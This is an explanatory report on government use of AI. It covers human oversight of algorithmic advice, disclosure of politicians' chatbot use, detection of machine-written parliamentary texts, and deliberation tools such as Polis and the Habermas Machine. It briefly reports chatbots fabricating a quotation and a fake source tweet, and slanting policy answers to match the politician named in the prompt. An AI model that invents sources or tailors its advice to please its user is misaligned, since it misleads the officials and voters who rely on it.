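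Having an official weigh an algorithm's advice works only if the official can really change the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. An official who signs off 100 results without the power to change them will probably, and justifiably, feel the same way.

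In the example, reading each of the 100 files for fifteen minutes would take 25 hours and remove half an error. The council might get more answerability for its money by naming an official who must reconsider any refusal that a household disputes. But some households will not complain, perhaps including those who most need the grant.

### Designing the review

In its 2026 checklist on human intervention, the EDPS calls for more formal and robust oversight where a system puts people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter checks elsewhere. Several design choices could improve a review, though the evidence for them is uneven.

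Reviewers can form a view before they see the tool's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked the measures less. Green discusses the method and doubts that it can make human oversight effective. The method would still give the council a record of how often the advice changed somebody's mind. For the grants, an official could read the file first. For the flood scheme, councillors could study the damage forecasts, the number of homes and the residents' evidence, and write down a preference before the engineer reveals the combined score. They should write it on paper, because a chatbot with access to the preference may tailor its advice to it.

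Showing several options keeps a recommendation from looking like the only reasonable choice, and showing uncertainty helps councillors judge how much to rely on it. A forecast of £22 million for Mill End looks different if the plausible range runs from £10 million to £45 million. But a tool calculates its range from the data it has. If the records omit uninsured floods, the range could be narrow and wrong, so the engineer should also say what is missing. Gosciak and colleagues found mixed evidence on similar measures for chatbots. Confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and software make the same kinds of mistake, and warnings can reduce trust in good advice as well as bad. They see more promise in exact quotations from the rules, which let caseworkers check the answer if they have the time and motivation. Almost 37% of their participants failed a demanding attention check.

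A council can also assign someone to argue against the recommendation. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who truly disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. Nine of the town's councillors already prefer Mill End. The town would probably gain more by letting them question the engineer and ask for another run of the forecast than by telling a Riverside supporter to play devil's advocate.

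A second tool can direct attention to the doubtful cases. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that researchers choosing studies for literature reviews used language models to double-check their decisions, and the models flagged mistakes that would have excluded relevant evidence. The paper adds that the wider effect of its recommendations is still unclear. For the grants, suppose a second tool disagrees with the first on 7 of the 10 wrong results and 9 of the 90 sound ones. The official then has 16 files to study instead of 100. If she corrects 6 of the 7 and wrongly overturns one of the 9, 5 errors remain instead of 9.5. The benefit depends on the tools making different mistakes, and two flood models trained on the same insurance claims would make the same mistake about Mill End.

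Officials also need enough time to weigh advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. An official who reviews 100 grants in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each, but with 16 she would have about 26 minutes. In Hindi's *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green observes that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. For councillors, having enough time may mean receiving the forecast two weeks before the vote instead of on the night.

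Time to review advice helps little if nobody knows enough to judge it. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that AI tools can erode institutional knowledge in public administration. Some of that knowledge may exist nowhere else. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested whether language models could decide which homeless people should get help first, and found that the models missed the tacit expertise in caseworkers' decisions. Knowledge may also improve the advice itself. In the theoretical model in Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), better-informed people receive more informative and less politically tilted advice from AI.

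However, someone can work in a job for years without knowing the subject well. In the food-stamp experiment, caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their performance, perhaps because they have to cover a dozen or more programmes. The town therefore needs someone who knows about floods specifically, and she will keep that skill only if she sometimes makes an estimate without the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly recommends designing the work so that overseers can master it and find it meaningful, which may also keep them attentive.

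Reviewers also need to be able to reject a tool's advice without being punished for it. The EDPS recommends that they have authority to act independently without fear of repercussions, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025). A council that makes officials write a page to justify each override, but nothing to justify agreement, penalises disagreement, even if unintentionally. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

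These safeguards don't cover advice that nobody else knows about. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026) interviewed people in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often experiment with commercial AI tools outside official channels. A councillor who is at home when she asks a chatbot about the flood scheme has no engineer with her to point out what the answer omits.

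### Signs of rubber-stamping

An auditor who suspects that reviewers are approving results without weighing them will probably look first at how often they override the tool. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate, though good advice would also produce one. A rate that looks healthy can be equally misleading. The reviewers in the grants example overturned 9.5 results in 100 and achieved almost nothing. Officials who overrode the tool only to refuse applicants they distrusted would also have a healthy-looking rate, so the auditor should check whose results they change and in which direction.

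Time spent per case is easy to measure, and five seconds is too short to weigh a complicated application. But a short time can also mean that the application was simple or that the official had read the file the day before, and a long time can mean that someone left the screen open during lunch. In the food-stamp experiment, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so response time did not show how strongly the suggestions affected their answers.

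If 80 households failed the same rule, giving them all the same written reasons may be the fairest treatment, even though 80 refusals containing the same paragraph look damning. Varied wording no longer suggests that someone thought about each case, because a language model can write 80 different justifications in a minute.

Planting cases with known answers gives better evidence. Airports, for example, insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The council could mix 20 invented applications in with the year's real grant applications, with the tool's result wrong in half of the invented ones. The share of wrong results that officials catch would give an estimate of c, and the share of sound results they overturn would give an estimate of f. Both estimates would be rough with only 20 cases, and officials may behave differently if they know that tests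 are coming.

The flood scheme is a single decision, so an auditor could not measure rates. The auditor would instead have to search the minutes and emails for a question whose answer could have changed the vote. "How many floods at Mill End never led to a claim?" would have been such a question, provided that the councillors waited for the answer before voting.

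## Disclosing the use of language models in briefings, motions and speeches

An auditor can trace a tool's influence on a vote only if somebody recorded its use. Suppose a councillor asks a chatbot at home for the best case for Riverside and repeats it in the debate. The minutes will record the argument as hers. The council knows that it uses the forecasting tool, because it pays for the licence, but the chatbot's answer is in a private account. Politicians in several countries disagree about whether a councillor should have to disclose this kind of help.

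### Ministers and their chatbots

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and a French service, LeChat, "for a second opinion". He would ask what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reports critics' reply that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. His press secretary said that he used the chatbots more as a sounding board and that no security-sensitive information went into them. Outsiders cannot tell how often the chatbots' answers changed his mind.

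Britain has released a partial record of one minister's use of ChatGPT. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request for the full ChatGPT history of its secretary of state, Peter Kyle (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). A month later it granted a narrower request for what he had asked in his official capacity. The department's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions, including which podcasts to appear on, what digital inclusion means and how to explain antimatter to a non-scientist. One question, about why smaller British businesses were slow to adopt AI, bore directly on policy. The answer listed ten reasons and proposed remedies, including government grants, without citing a source for any of them. The release does not show whether any of the answers affected what Kyle did. According to AlgorithmWatch,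 the government has since rejected broader requests of this kind as "vexatious".

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry defines official use narrowly enough, but then a request for official records would miss the use most likely to shape his decisions.

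In Ireland the argument is about parliamentary questions, which members of the Dáil, the lower house, put to ministers. Members had submitted more than 41,000 by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) reports concern that AI was behind the surge, though the totals alone cannot show that. A chatbot makes questions quick to write, but officials still have to answer them. If each answer takes two hours, 12,000 extra questions would take officials 24,000 hours. Sweden had a similar dispute in 2024, when the Social Democrat Olle Thorell used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers.

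*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish departments said in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not generate answers to TDs' questions with them. The finance department had already taken this view in 2025 and extended it to designing or drafting policy, according to *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (The Irish Times, 2025). The ban makes sense because ministers account to parliament by answering questions, and if software wrote both the question and the answer, two politicians could put their names to an exchange that neither had thought about. But outsiders would struggle to check compliance, and the word "generate" may still allow civil servants to use a model to find facts or shorten a draft.

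Northern Ireland's first ministers said in a May 2026 reply that their department uses approved AI tools to draft and refine briefing materials (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 44967/22-27*). A briefing may matter more than a formal answer because the minister reads it before deciding.

### Looking for machine-written text in two parliaments

Admissions by a few politicians are weak evidence of how common the practice is. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, tried to measure it from the texts. They collected 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament, dated January 2021 to April 2026, and 13,565 motions proposed by members of Sweden's parliament between autumn 2021 and April 2026. The British statements normally come from ministers, who have civil servants to draft them.

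The researchers first needed human and machine writing on the same subjects. For each country, they took 1,400 texts from before chatbots were public, had a language model summarise each one, and then had a model write a full text from the summary. Because the topics matched, a classifier trained on the pairs had to rely mainly on style.

The classifier gives a weight to every word, and to every pair of neighbouring words, that appears often enough in the training texts. The starting weight is

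w = (m − h) / (m + h)

where m is how often the word occurs in the machine-written texts and h is how often it occurs in the human ones. A word found 30 times in machine text and 10 times in human text starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To judge a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and flags the text if the total is zero or more. Anyone can inspect the sum. "United Kingdom" pushes it towards a machine and "UK" towards a person, but no single word settles the matter. One machine-written sentence scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" cut the score to 8.8, and after several more substitutions it was still 2.9.

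Suvanto and colleagues ran the classifier on whole texts and then on separate paragraphs. In the second test they skipped paragraphs of fewer than 30 words and ignored scores close to zero. The table gives the percentage of texts with at least one flagged paragraph and the percentage flagged when the classifier was run on the whole text.

| UK year | Any paragraph | Whole text | Swedish session | Any paragraph | Whole text |
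|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 2021–22 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 2023 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 2022–23 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 2023–24 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 8.1 | 0.2 | 2024–25 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 2026 (to April) | 15.5 | 2.1 | 2025–26 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so flags from 2021 and from the 2021–22 Swedish session are almost certainly false alarms. Checking whole texts produced only one such flag in each country. Checking paragraphs produced a false-alarm rate of 1.0% in Sweden. If that rate has not changed, about one in ten of the motions with a flagged paragraph in 2025–26 is also a false alarm.

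The British baseline is less steady: the share of statements with a flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% to 3.5% in 2022, when hardly anyone in Parliament could have been using a chatbot. The increase is only about ten statements, so it may be chance, or ministers may have been writing about new subjects using new words. If the error rate is 3.5%, about one in five of the British statements with a flagged paragraph in 2026 would be a false alarm. Longer statements are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each paragraph has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, a statement with 12 paragraphs has a 2.4% chance of at least one, and a statement with 24 has a 4.7% chance.

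After allowing for these errors, roughly 8.5% of the latest Swedish motions and 12% or 13% of the latest British statements seem to contain machine-written paragraphs. The Swedish whole-text figures are the most convincing, because they rose from almost nothing to 6.5% over thousands of motions. The British whole-text figure for 2026 covers only four months and, judging by the published percentages, represents about seven statements out of 330. True use could be higher in both countries, since the classifier may miss text that a person has edited.

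None of the texts disclosed the use of a language model. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and read every match. The study tested neither speeches nor laws, so Euronews' headline, *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), overstates its findings.

The study also cannot show who made the political judgement in a flagged text. The machine-written training texts all began as summaries of points that a person had made, so the classifier learned to recognise a model expanding on someone else's points. A member may have decided everything in a flagged motion. Another could take an entire policy from a chatbot, write it up in her own words and probably escape detection. The classifier would also not detect Kristersson's use of a model for second opinions.

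### Why name a chatbot when speechwriters go unnamed?

Politicians have always read out words that other people wrote, and most listeners know it. A minister who delivers a speech adopts it, and nobody expects her to name the writer. According to Min, the Scottish MP Graham Leadbitter defends his AI-drafted speeches in much the same way, saying that he chooses the subject and the evidence and checks that the result fits his aims. The Irish TD Ken O'Flynn, defending the number of questions he submits, says the test is whether the information is accurate and the questions legitimate, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Independent Ireland TD defends high number of PQs submitted* (2026).

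Using a language model without disclosing it is not plagiarism. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) point out in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* that plagiarism means taking another person's work, and a model's output is not a person's work. They still favour disclosure, arguing that a policy's legitimacy depends on people being able to understand how policymakers drafted it.

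Errors might seem a simpler reason for disclosure. In June 2025 Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, quoted the journalist Elina Pahnke in a speech, but an AI tool had made up the quotation. The Local's *Sweden's Deputy PM admits to using fake AI quote in landmark speech* (2025) reports that Busch apologised. Ciaran Mullooly, an Irish member of the European Parliament, used AI for a letter urging more aid for Gaza. The Journal's *Political parties scramble to introduce policies around AI use* reports that the letter inadvertently quoted the pop group Swedish House Mafia and told the story of a girl in Rafah without indicating that she was fictional.

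Human speechwriters also get quotations wrong, but they can usually explain where they found them. When Busch's team asked the tool for its source, the answer included a supposedly deleted tweet, with counts of likes and reposts, that seems never to have existed. A label disclosing the tool's use would not have made the quotation genuine, and somebody still needed to look it up. Errors are mainly a reason to check a text, whether or not anyone discloses how it was written.

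A better reason for disclosure is that a model can slant a text in ways a politician may not notice, whereas a speechwriter works for her and usually shares her aims. AlgorithmWatch gave models prompts that officials might write and changed details such as the name of the politician who would receive the answer. In one case, switching between a centre-left and a centre-right politician reversed the answer to which policy the "evidence most strongly supports", even though the prompt had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Other tests showed no such effect, so we can't tell from this result how often it happens, but a minister reading that briefing would have had no reason to suspect that the answer depended on the politician named in the prompt.

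Members of rival parties may all use the same two or three language models, whereas their parties employ different speechwriters. If a dozen briefings agree, the agreement may come from the product used to write them. Fergal Dennehy, Lord Mayor of Cork, says that motions and questions to his council now share the same subsections and formats. A council couldn't measure this from one speech and would need many members to disclose that they used a model and name the product.

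Dennehy's own case suggests that disclosing who supplied a speech is sometimes more important than disclosing that a model drafted it. Kildare Nationalist's *Cork Lord Mayor admits using AI and ChatGPT to help write speeches* describes a speech he gave at a data-centre company, CloudCIX, in which he called the firm a cornerstone of Cork's digital infrastructure. The company's founder had given him the text after feeding the facts to a chatbot. It would have been accurate to disclose that AI had drafted the speech, but listeners had more reason to know that the praise came from the company itself.

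A much older test is whether the speaker can defend the text. A councillor who can explain where the £30 million comes from, and what would change her mind about Riverside, has made the speech her own, regardless of how it was drafted. This test needs no detection software, and it can also be used to identify people who read out an aide's work without understanding it. However, nobody may ever ask questions about a written motion, and people can sincerely defend an idea after forgetting where they got it. Disclosure is therefore most useful when a tool supplied evidence or arguments, and adds very little when it tidied the sentences.

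### What existing rules ask for

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024. It tells parliaments to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", in a passage quoted by Suvanto and colleagues. Under a companion document, members should communicate clearly about when and how they use AI. Read literally, the labelling rule applies equally to a motion whose grammar was corrected by AI and one whose policy came from a chatbot, and a version number would not help a voter tell them apart. Suvanto and colleagues call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of such guidelines. That seems too strong, since they acknowledge that none is binding.

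The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democratic institutions abroad, issued guidelines for parliaments in 2024. They mostly cover how a parliament should choose, secure and oversee AI systems and train its staff, so they are more useful to a clerk buying transcription software than to a member using a chatbot on her phone.

The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) come from researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa and are meant for policymakers generally. They require a named person to answer for each decision to which a model contributes. They also require fuller disclosure as the model's role moves from wording to substance. Naming the responsible person probably matters more than labelling a text "AI-assisted", because the label alone leaves a parliament with nobody to question.

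Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice in a note at the end of their paper. They explain that they used a language model to help collect and synthesise sources, criticise key parts, produce the first draft of a table and help with the final edit. They add that the argument is their own, that they verified the factual claims and that they take responsibility for the content. A sceptical reader can use the note to decide which parts to check first, but it would be too long for a two-minute speech.

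Political parties have been slower to adopt policies on AI. When The Journal contacted every party in the Dáil after Mullooly's letter, none had one for its representatives. In June 2026, MEPs from Fianna Fáil, one of Ireland's governing parties, proposed guidelines restricting the use of AI in speeches and policy. According to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026), one of the MEPs, Barry Andrews, used AI to help write the draft guidelines.

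Public opinion gives politicians a reason not to disclose that they use language models. *Democracy by Algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed people in the UK and Japan. According to Suvanto and colleagues' summary, nearly half of the UK respondents did not support members of parliament using AI assistants. The survey was about parliamentary decisions, so people may object less to help with drafting. Still, members who disclose their use risk losing votes, and they are unlikely to be found out if they say nothing. Only four TDs told The Journal that they used AI in their work, yet most of the TDs it asked thought politicians should disclose when AI drafts a speech or statement. A disclosure rule that applied to all politicians would remove the disadvantage of disclosing before others do.

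### A graded scheme

CRAFT leaves open how many grades of disclosure there should be. A council could use five.

| What the tool did | Example in the flood case | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the wording | Corrects the grammar of a councillor's speech | Nothing in the speech; a general entry in a public list of the tools she uses |
| Found or summarised material | Condenses a 60-page river survey for a briefing | A line beside the summary with the tool, the source and the name of whoever checked it |
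| Drafted from a person's points | Turns her four points into a motion | A short note on the motion, naming the tool |
| Supplied evidence or arguments | Produces a claim that building at Mill End would block the main road | Which claim came from the tool, and who verified it |
| Recommended a decision | Names Riverside when she asks how to vote | A statement before the vote and an entry in the decision record, with the question and answer kept for auditors |

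The grade should depend on what remains in the final text, not on what the councillor asked for. If she asks for a grammar check and keeps a new figure for flood losses that the tool added, the tool has supplied evidence. Disclosure also has to start with whoever used the tool, because a councillor cannot tell the public that a model summarised the river survey if the engineer never told her.

Private thinking is the hardest case for disclosure. Politicians ask friends and spouses for second opinions without reporting it, and a duty to publish every prompt might stop ministers from asking basic questions like Kyle's about antimatter. A public list of each member's tools and their usual purposes, similar to the registers of government software, would intrude less. It would also show if half the council relied on one company. If Kristersson asked a chatbot for objections and rejected them all,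 an entry in the list would be enough, but an answer that changed his decision would belong in the record of that decision. He would have to judge whether an answer had changed his decision, and he might not always know.

A council should not enforce disclosure rules with a classifier that detects AI-written text. At Sweden's early error rate, 1,000 motions written without AI would produce about ten false accusations. Members can instead ask each other whether they used AI. In Dáil Éireann's *Questions for Written Answer* (2026), the TD Peadar Tóibín asked Ireland's prime minister in January whether he or his officials had used AI to write speeches or answers to parliamentary questions. If the rules punished a false reply but not the use of a chatbot, a member who had used one would have more reason to admit it.

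## Collecting opinions on a deliberation platform

Councillors also depend on software to find out what residents think. Suppose that before the flood vote the council opens a deliberation platform, an online service where people state, rate and discuss opinions on a public question. A month later the councillors receive a one-page report of the points participants agreed on. What is on that page depends on residents' opinions, but also on the council's question, the statements it posted at the start, which statements the moderator rejected, the order in which people saw the statements and the rule that ranked them.

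The wording of a question can exclude opinions before anyone votes. In 2019, during the Yellow Vest protests, the French government and the protesters ran rival online debates using technology from the same company. According to *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), the government's site offered four themes and a restrictive questionnaire, and users could not debate or see which proposals were popular. The protesters' site had eight themes, asked people to support their proposals with explanations and sources, and let them argue, vote and see the rankings. Different people may have used the two sites, so design alone may not explain every difference in the results. But anyone whose complaint fell outside the government's four themes could not submit it there. In the town, residents could propose flood-proofing grants for both areas if they were asked "How should the town protect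 itself from floods?" but not if they were asked "Riverside or Mill End?"

### What participants see on Polis

Polis is free software that governments in Taiwan, Finland, Britain and elsewhere have used. It shows each participant one short statement at a time, such as "Protect the shops first", and the participant clicks agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis "conversations". The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and a typical first visit lasted about four minutes.

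The organisers write the opening statements, a median of 23 per conversation. They do not seem to have written these to get agreement, because 29% of votes on opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17% on participants' statements. Opening statements can still influence a conversation by setting its subject. If all 23 were about flood walls, a resident might never think to mention drains.

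Organisers also moderate the statements participants add. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, which hides a new statement until a moderator approves it. Overall, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements, and Polis does not tell people what happened to theirs. Rejected statements that had already collected ten votes drew more passes than others but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones, though nobody can check this for statements rejected before other participants saw them.

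Participants cannot choose which statement comes next. Polis draws it at random, giving each statement a weight of

[(1 − p)(1 + E) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

where p is the share of voters who passed, a is the share who agreed, E measures how strongly the statement separates participants, and S is the number of votes so far. The last factor helps new statements get their first votes. The formula also strongly favours popular statements. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and the same E, but everyone agreed with one and disagreed with the other. Polis adjusts the shares slightly so that none is ever zero, which makes a 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. After squaring, the first statement is 121 times as likely to come up next. If the first ten voters are Riverside shopkeepers who reject "Protect the uninsured homes first", Mill End residents who log on later may rarely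 see it.

Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug switched this formula off, and Polis gave all statements the same chance. Two councils that asked the same question, one in 2024 and one in 2026, could have received different results partly because of a bug that neither knew about.

Polis also assumes that people agree with the statements they submit, and records an "agree" vote for them. Gelauff was able to use people's other votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements for about half of the statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of those. The method is rough, but some people probably do post an opponent's claim to see how others will vote on it.

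### From a table of votes to opinion groups

Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a public collection of Polis data, the median conversation had 15.5% of its cells filled. The software then takes four steps.

1. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, so someone who never saw a statement counts as having a typical opinion of it.
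2. It reduces the table to a flat map. With 128 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 128 dimensions. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants differ most and keeps only those. In the town, one direction might run from Riverside's supporters to Mill End's.
3. It sorts participants into between two and five groups of people who are close together on the map. The method, k-means, places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Polis normally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes.
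4. It gives each statement a consensus score, which is high only if every group tends to agree with it.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that principal component analysis was not meant for yes-or-no data and doubts that this way of grouping people suits the purpose. The map also omits any disagreement that does not lie along its two main directions, such as a dispute about drains that divides residents within both neighbourhoods.

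Polis updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number in 70 of 112 conversations, a higher one in 33 and a lower one in 9. He does not claim that his numbers are better. Polis reported exactly two groups, the lowest number it can choose, in about three-quarters of the conversations. A councillor who reads that the town "divides into two camps" should know that Polis cannot report a single group.

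### Three rules and three winners

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added numbers keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. With no votes the estimate is one half, and a single agreement raises it to two-thirds rather than one. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together.

Suppose 100 residents take part and Polis finds a group of 60, mostly from Riverside, and a group of 40, mostly from Mill End. Everyone votes on both of these statements. Statement 1, "Protect the shops first", wins 60 agreements in the larger group and 12 in the smaller. Statement 2, "Publish all the flood records before the vote", wins 39 and 26. Their scores are:

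Statement 1 = 61/62 × 13/42 = 0.30

Statement 2 = 40/62 × 27/42 = 0.41

A simple count puts statement 1 ahead by 72% to 65%, but Polis ranks statement 2 higher. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the score is meant to counter a "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it.

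Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, rewards support from both sides without multiplying. It ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Adding a third statement, "Protect the uninsured homes first", shows that the two methods can also produce different rankings.

| Statement | Larger group (60) | Smaller group (40) | All 100 | Polis score | Lowest support in either group |
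|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shops first | 60 | 12 | 72% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 2. Publish the records | 39 | 26 | 65% | 0.41 | 65% |
| 3. Uninsured homes first | 27 | 40 | 67% | 0.44 | 45% |

Each rule picks a different winner. Polis puts statement 3 first because everyone in the smaller group agrees with it, even though most of the larger group does not. The choice of rule is political, like the choice of how much weight to give damage in the flood tool. Counting everyone equally makes sense if the council has to spend the money one way or the other. A rule that rewards support across groups is better for finding proposals that the losing side could accept, but it can give a few people something close to a veto. If 95 people agree with a statement and a group of 5 all disagree, the statement's Polis score is only 0.14.

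The number of groups also affects the scores. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five, so councillors cannot compare scores from different conversations. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary significantly depending on how the software draws the groups.

Blair and colleagues tested how much this matters, using a survey from the 2007 French presidential election in which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but Polis's method ranked him 11th of the 12 candidates because the score depended on one particular way of dividing the voters. They then hid some of the votes to imitate how Polis chooses what to show. When only a small share of the votes remained, as is often the case in real Polis conversations, Polis's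 ranking tended to run opposite to its ranking with all the votes.

Their alternative doesn't use fixed groups. To score a statement, it divides voters into those who agree and those who disagree with each of the other statements in turn, and checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides. It then averages the results. Two versions of this method put Bayrou first, and both stayed much more stable when votes were missing. The average still depends on which statements people write. If 30 of 50 statements in a conversation about floods were about parking, divisions over parking would dominate the average.

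High agreement can also mean that a statement has little content. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a measure of common ground should account for how much an issue matters, because the most widely approved statements may be less relevant. For example, nearly everyone in town would agree that floods are bad, but their agreement would not help anyone choose a site.

### The Habermas Machine

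Votes on short statements give participants little chance to explain themselves or work out a compromise. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities tried to address this with language models. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with a total of 5,734 people in Britain.

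In a typical session, five people each spend a few minutes privately writing what they think about a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from the five opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system treats these predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system revises the statement, and the participants rank the new versions. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings.

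To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated it higher for quality and agreed with it more strongly, though not just because it was longer. But the mediators were amateurs with brief training, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional.

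Discussion through the machine also moved groups toward agreement. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion with unanimous views rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such shift. However, an exploratory analysis found a similar shift when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

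The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight, measured by text similarity, of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so a minority can lose supporters even when it has more than its share of influence on the text.

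Most participants came from an online recruitment site. For a separate trial, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, used random selection to find 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The trial left out the expert evidence that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group believed that Mill End never floods, their agreed statement could repeat the mistake.

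According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that training a system to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, which does not organise discussion around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record continuing disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think it is fair. That is a reasonable defence of the statement as a summary, but it means high endorsement is less useful to a decision-maker. For example, all five members of a group might endorse "The council should protect both homes and shops" even though the council cannot afford to protect both.

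Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding the choices behind its training and its ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had produced the statements, so the experiment with human mediators doesn't seem to separate the effect of that trust from the effect of the machine's writing quality.

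Spang and Coeckelbergh argue in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a response to the study, that equal treatment may also be unfair when people have different amounts to lose. The simulated election gives the same weight to a family whose kitchen floods as to someone who lives on a hill. It could give the family more weight, but someone would have to decide how much.

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and other members of the same team mostly analyse the earlier results. They report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. They also point out that designers could change the election rule to strengthen minorities, and that rankings give people less reason to exaggerate how strongly they feel. But they concede that the opacity of language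 models can undermine the legitimacy of their output, and that few studies have tested how well such tools work.

The 2026 paper presents the Habermas Machine as a possible answer to the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", that mass participation, political equality and careful discussion are hard to achieve together. The system might ease this problem if it worked for thousands of people, but the 2024 trials used groups of no more than five. The researchers expect the method to work for hundreds. The original study also acknowledges that people who only exchange texts with software may miss the chance to build relationships.

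### People who never log on

On most platforms, people decide for themselves whether to take part. Those with spare time, strong feelings or a friend on the council are more likely to hear about a conversation and join it. For example, *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that uses Polis. The consultation had 104 online voters and 44 self-invited people at a workshop. These participants' views can't be used to estimate what share of Taiwan's 23 million people agreed with them, though they may have been worth hearing.

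More participants would not make a conversation representative of the public. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had more than 33,000 participants, but they were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, and adding more such supporters would not have produced a cross-section of Germany.

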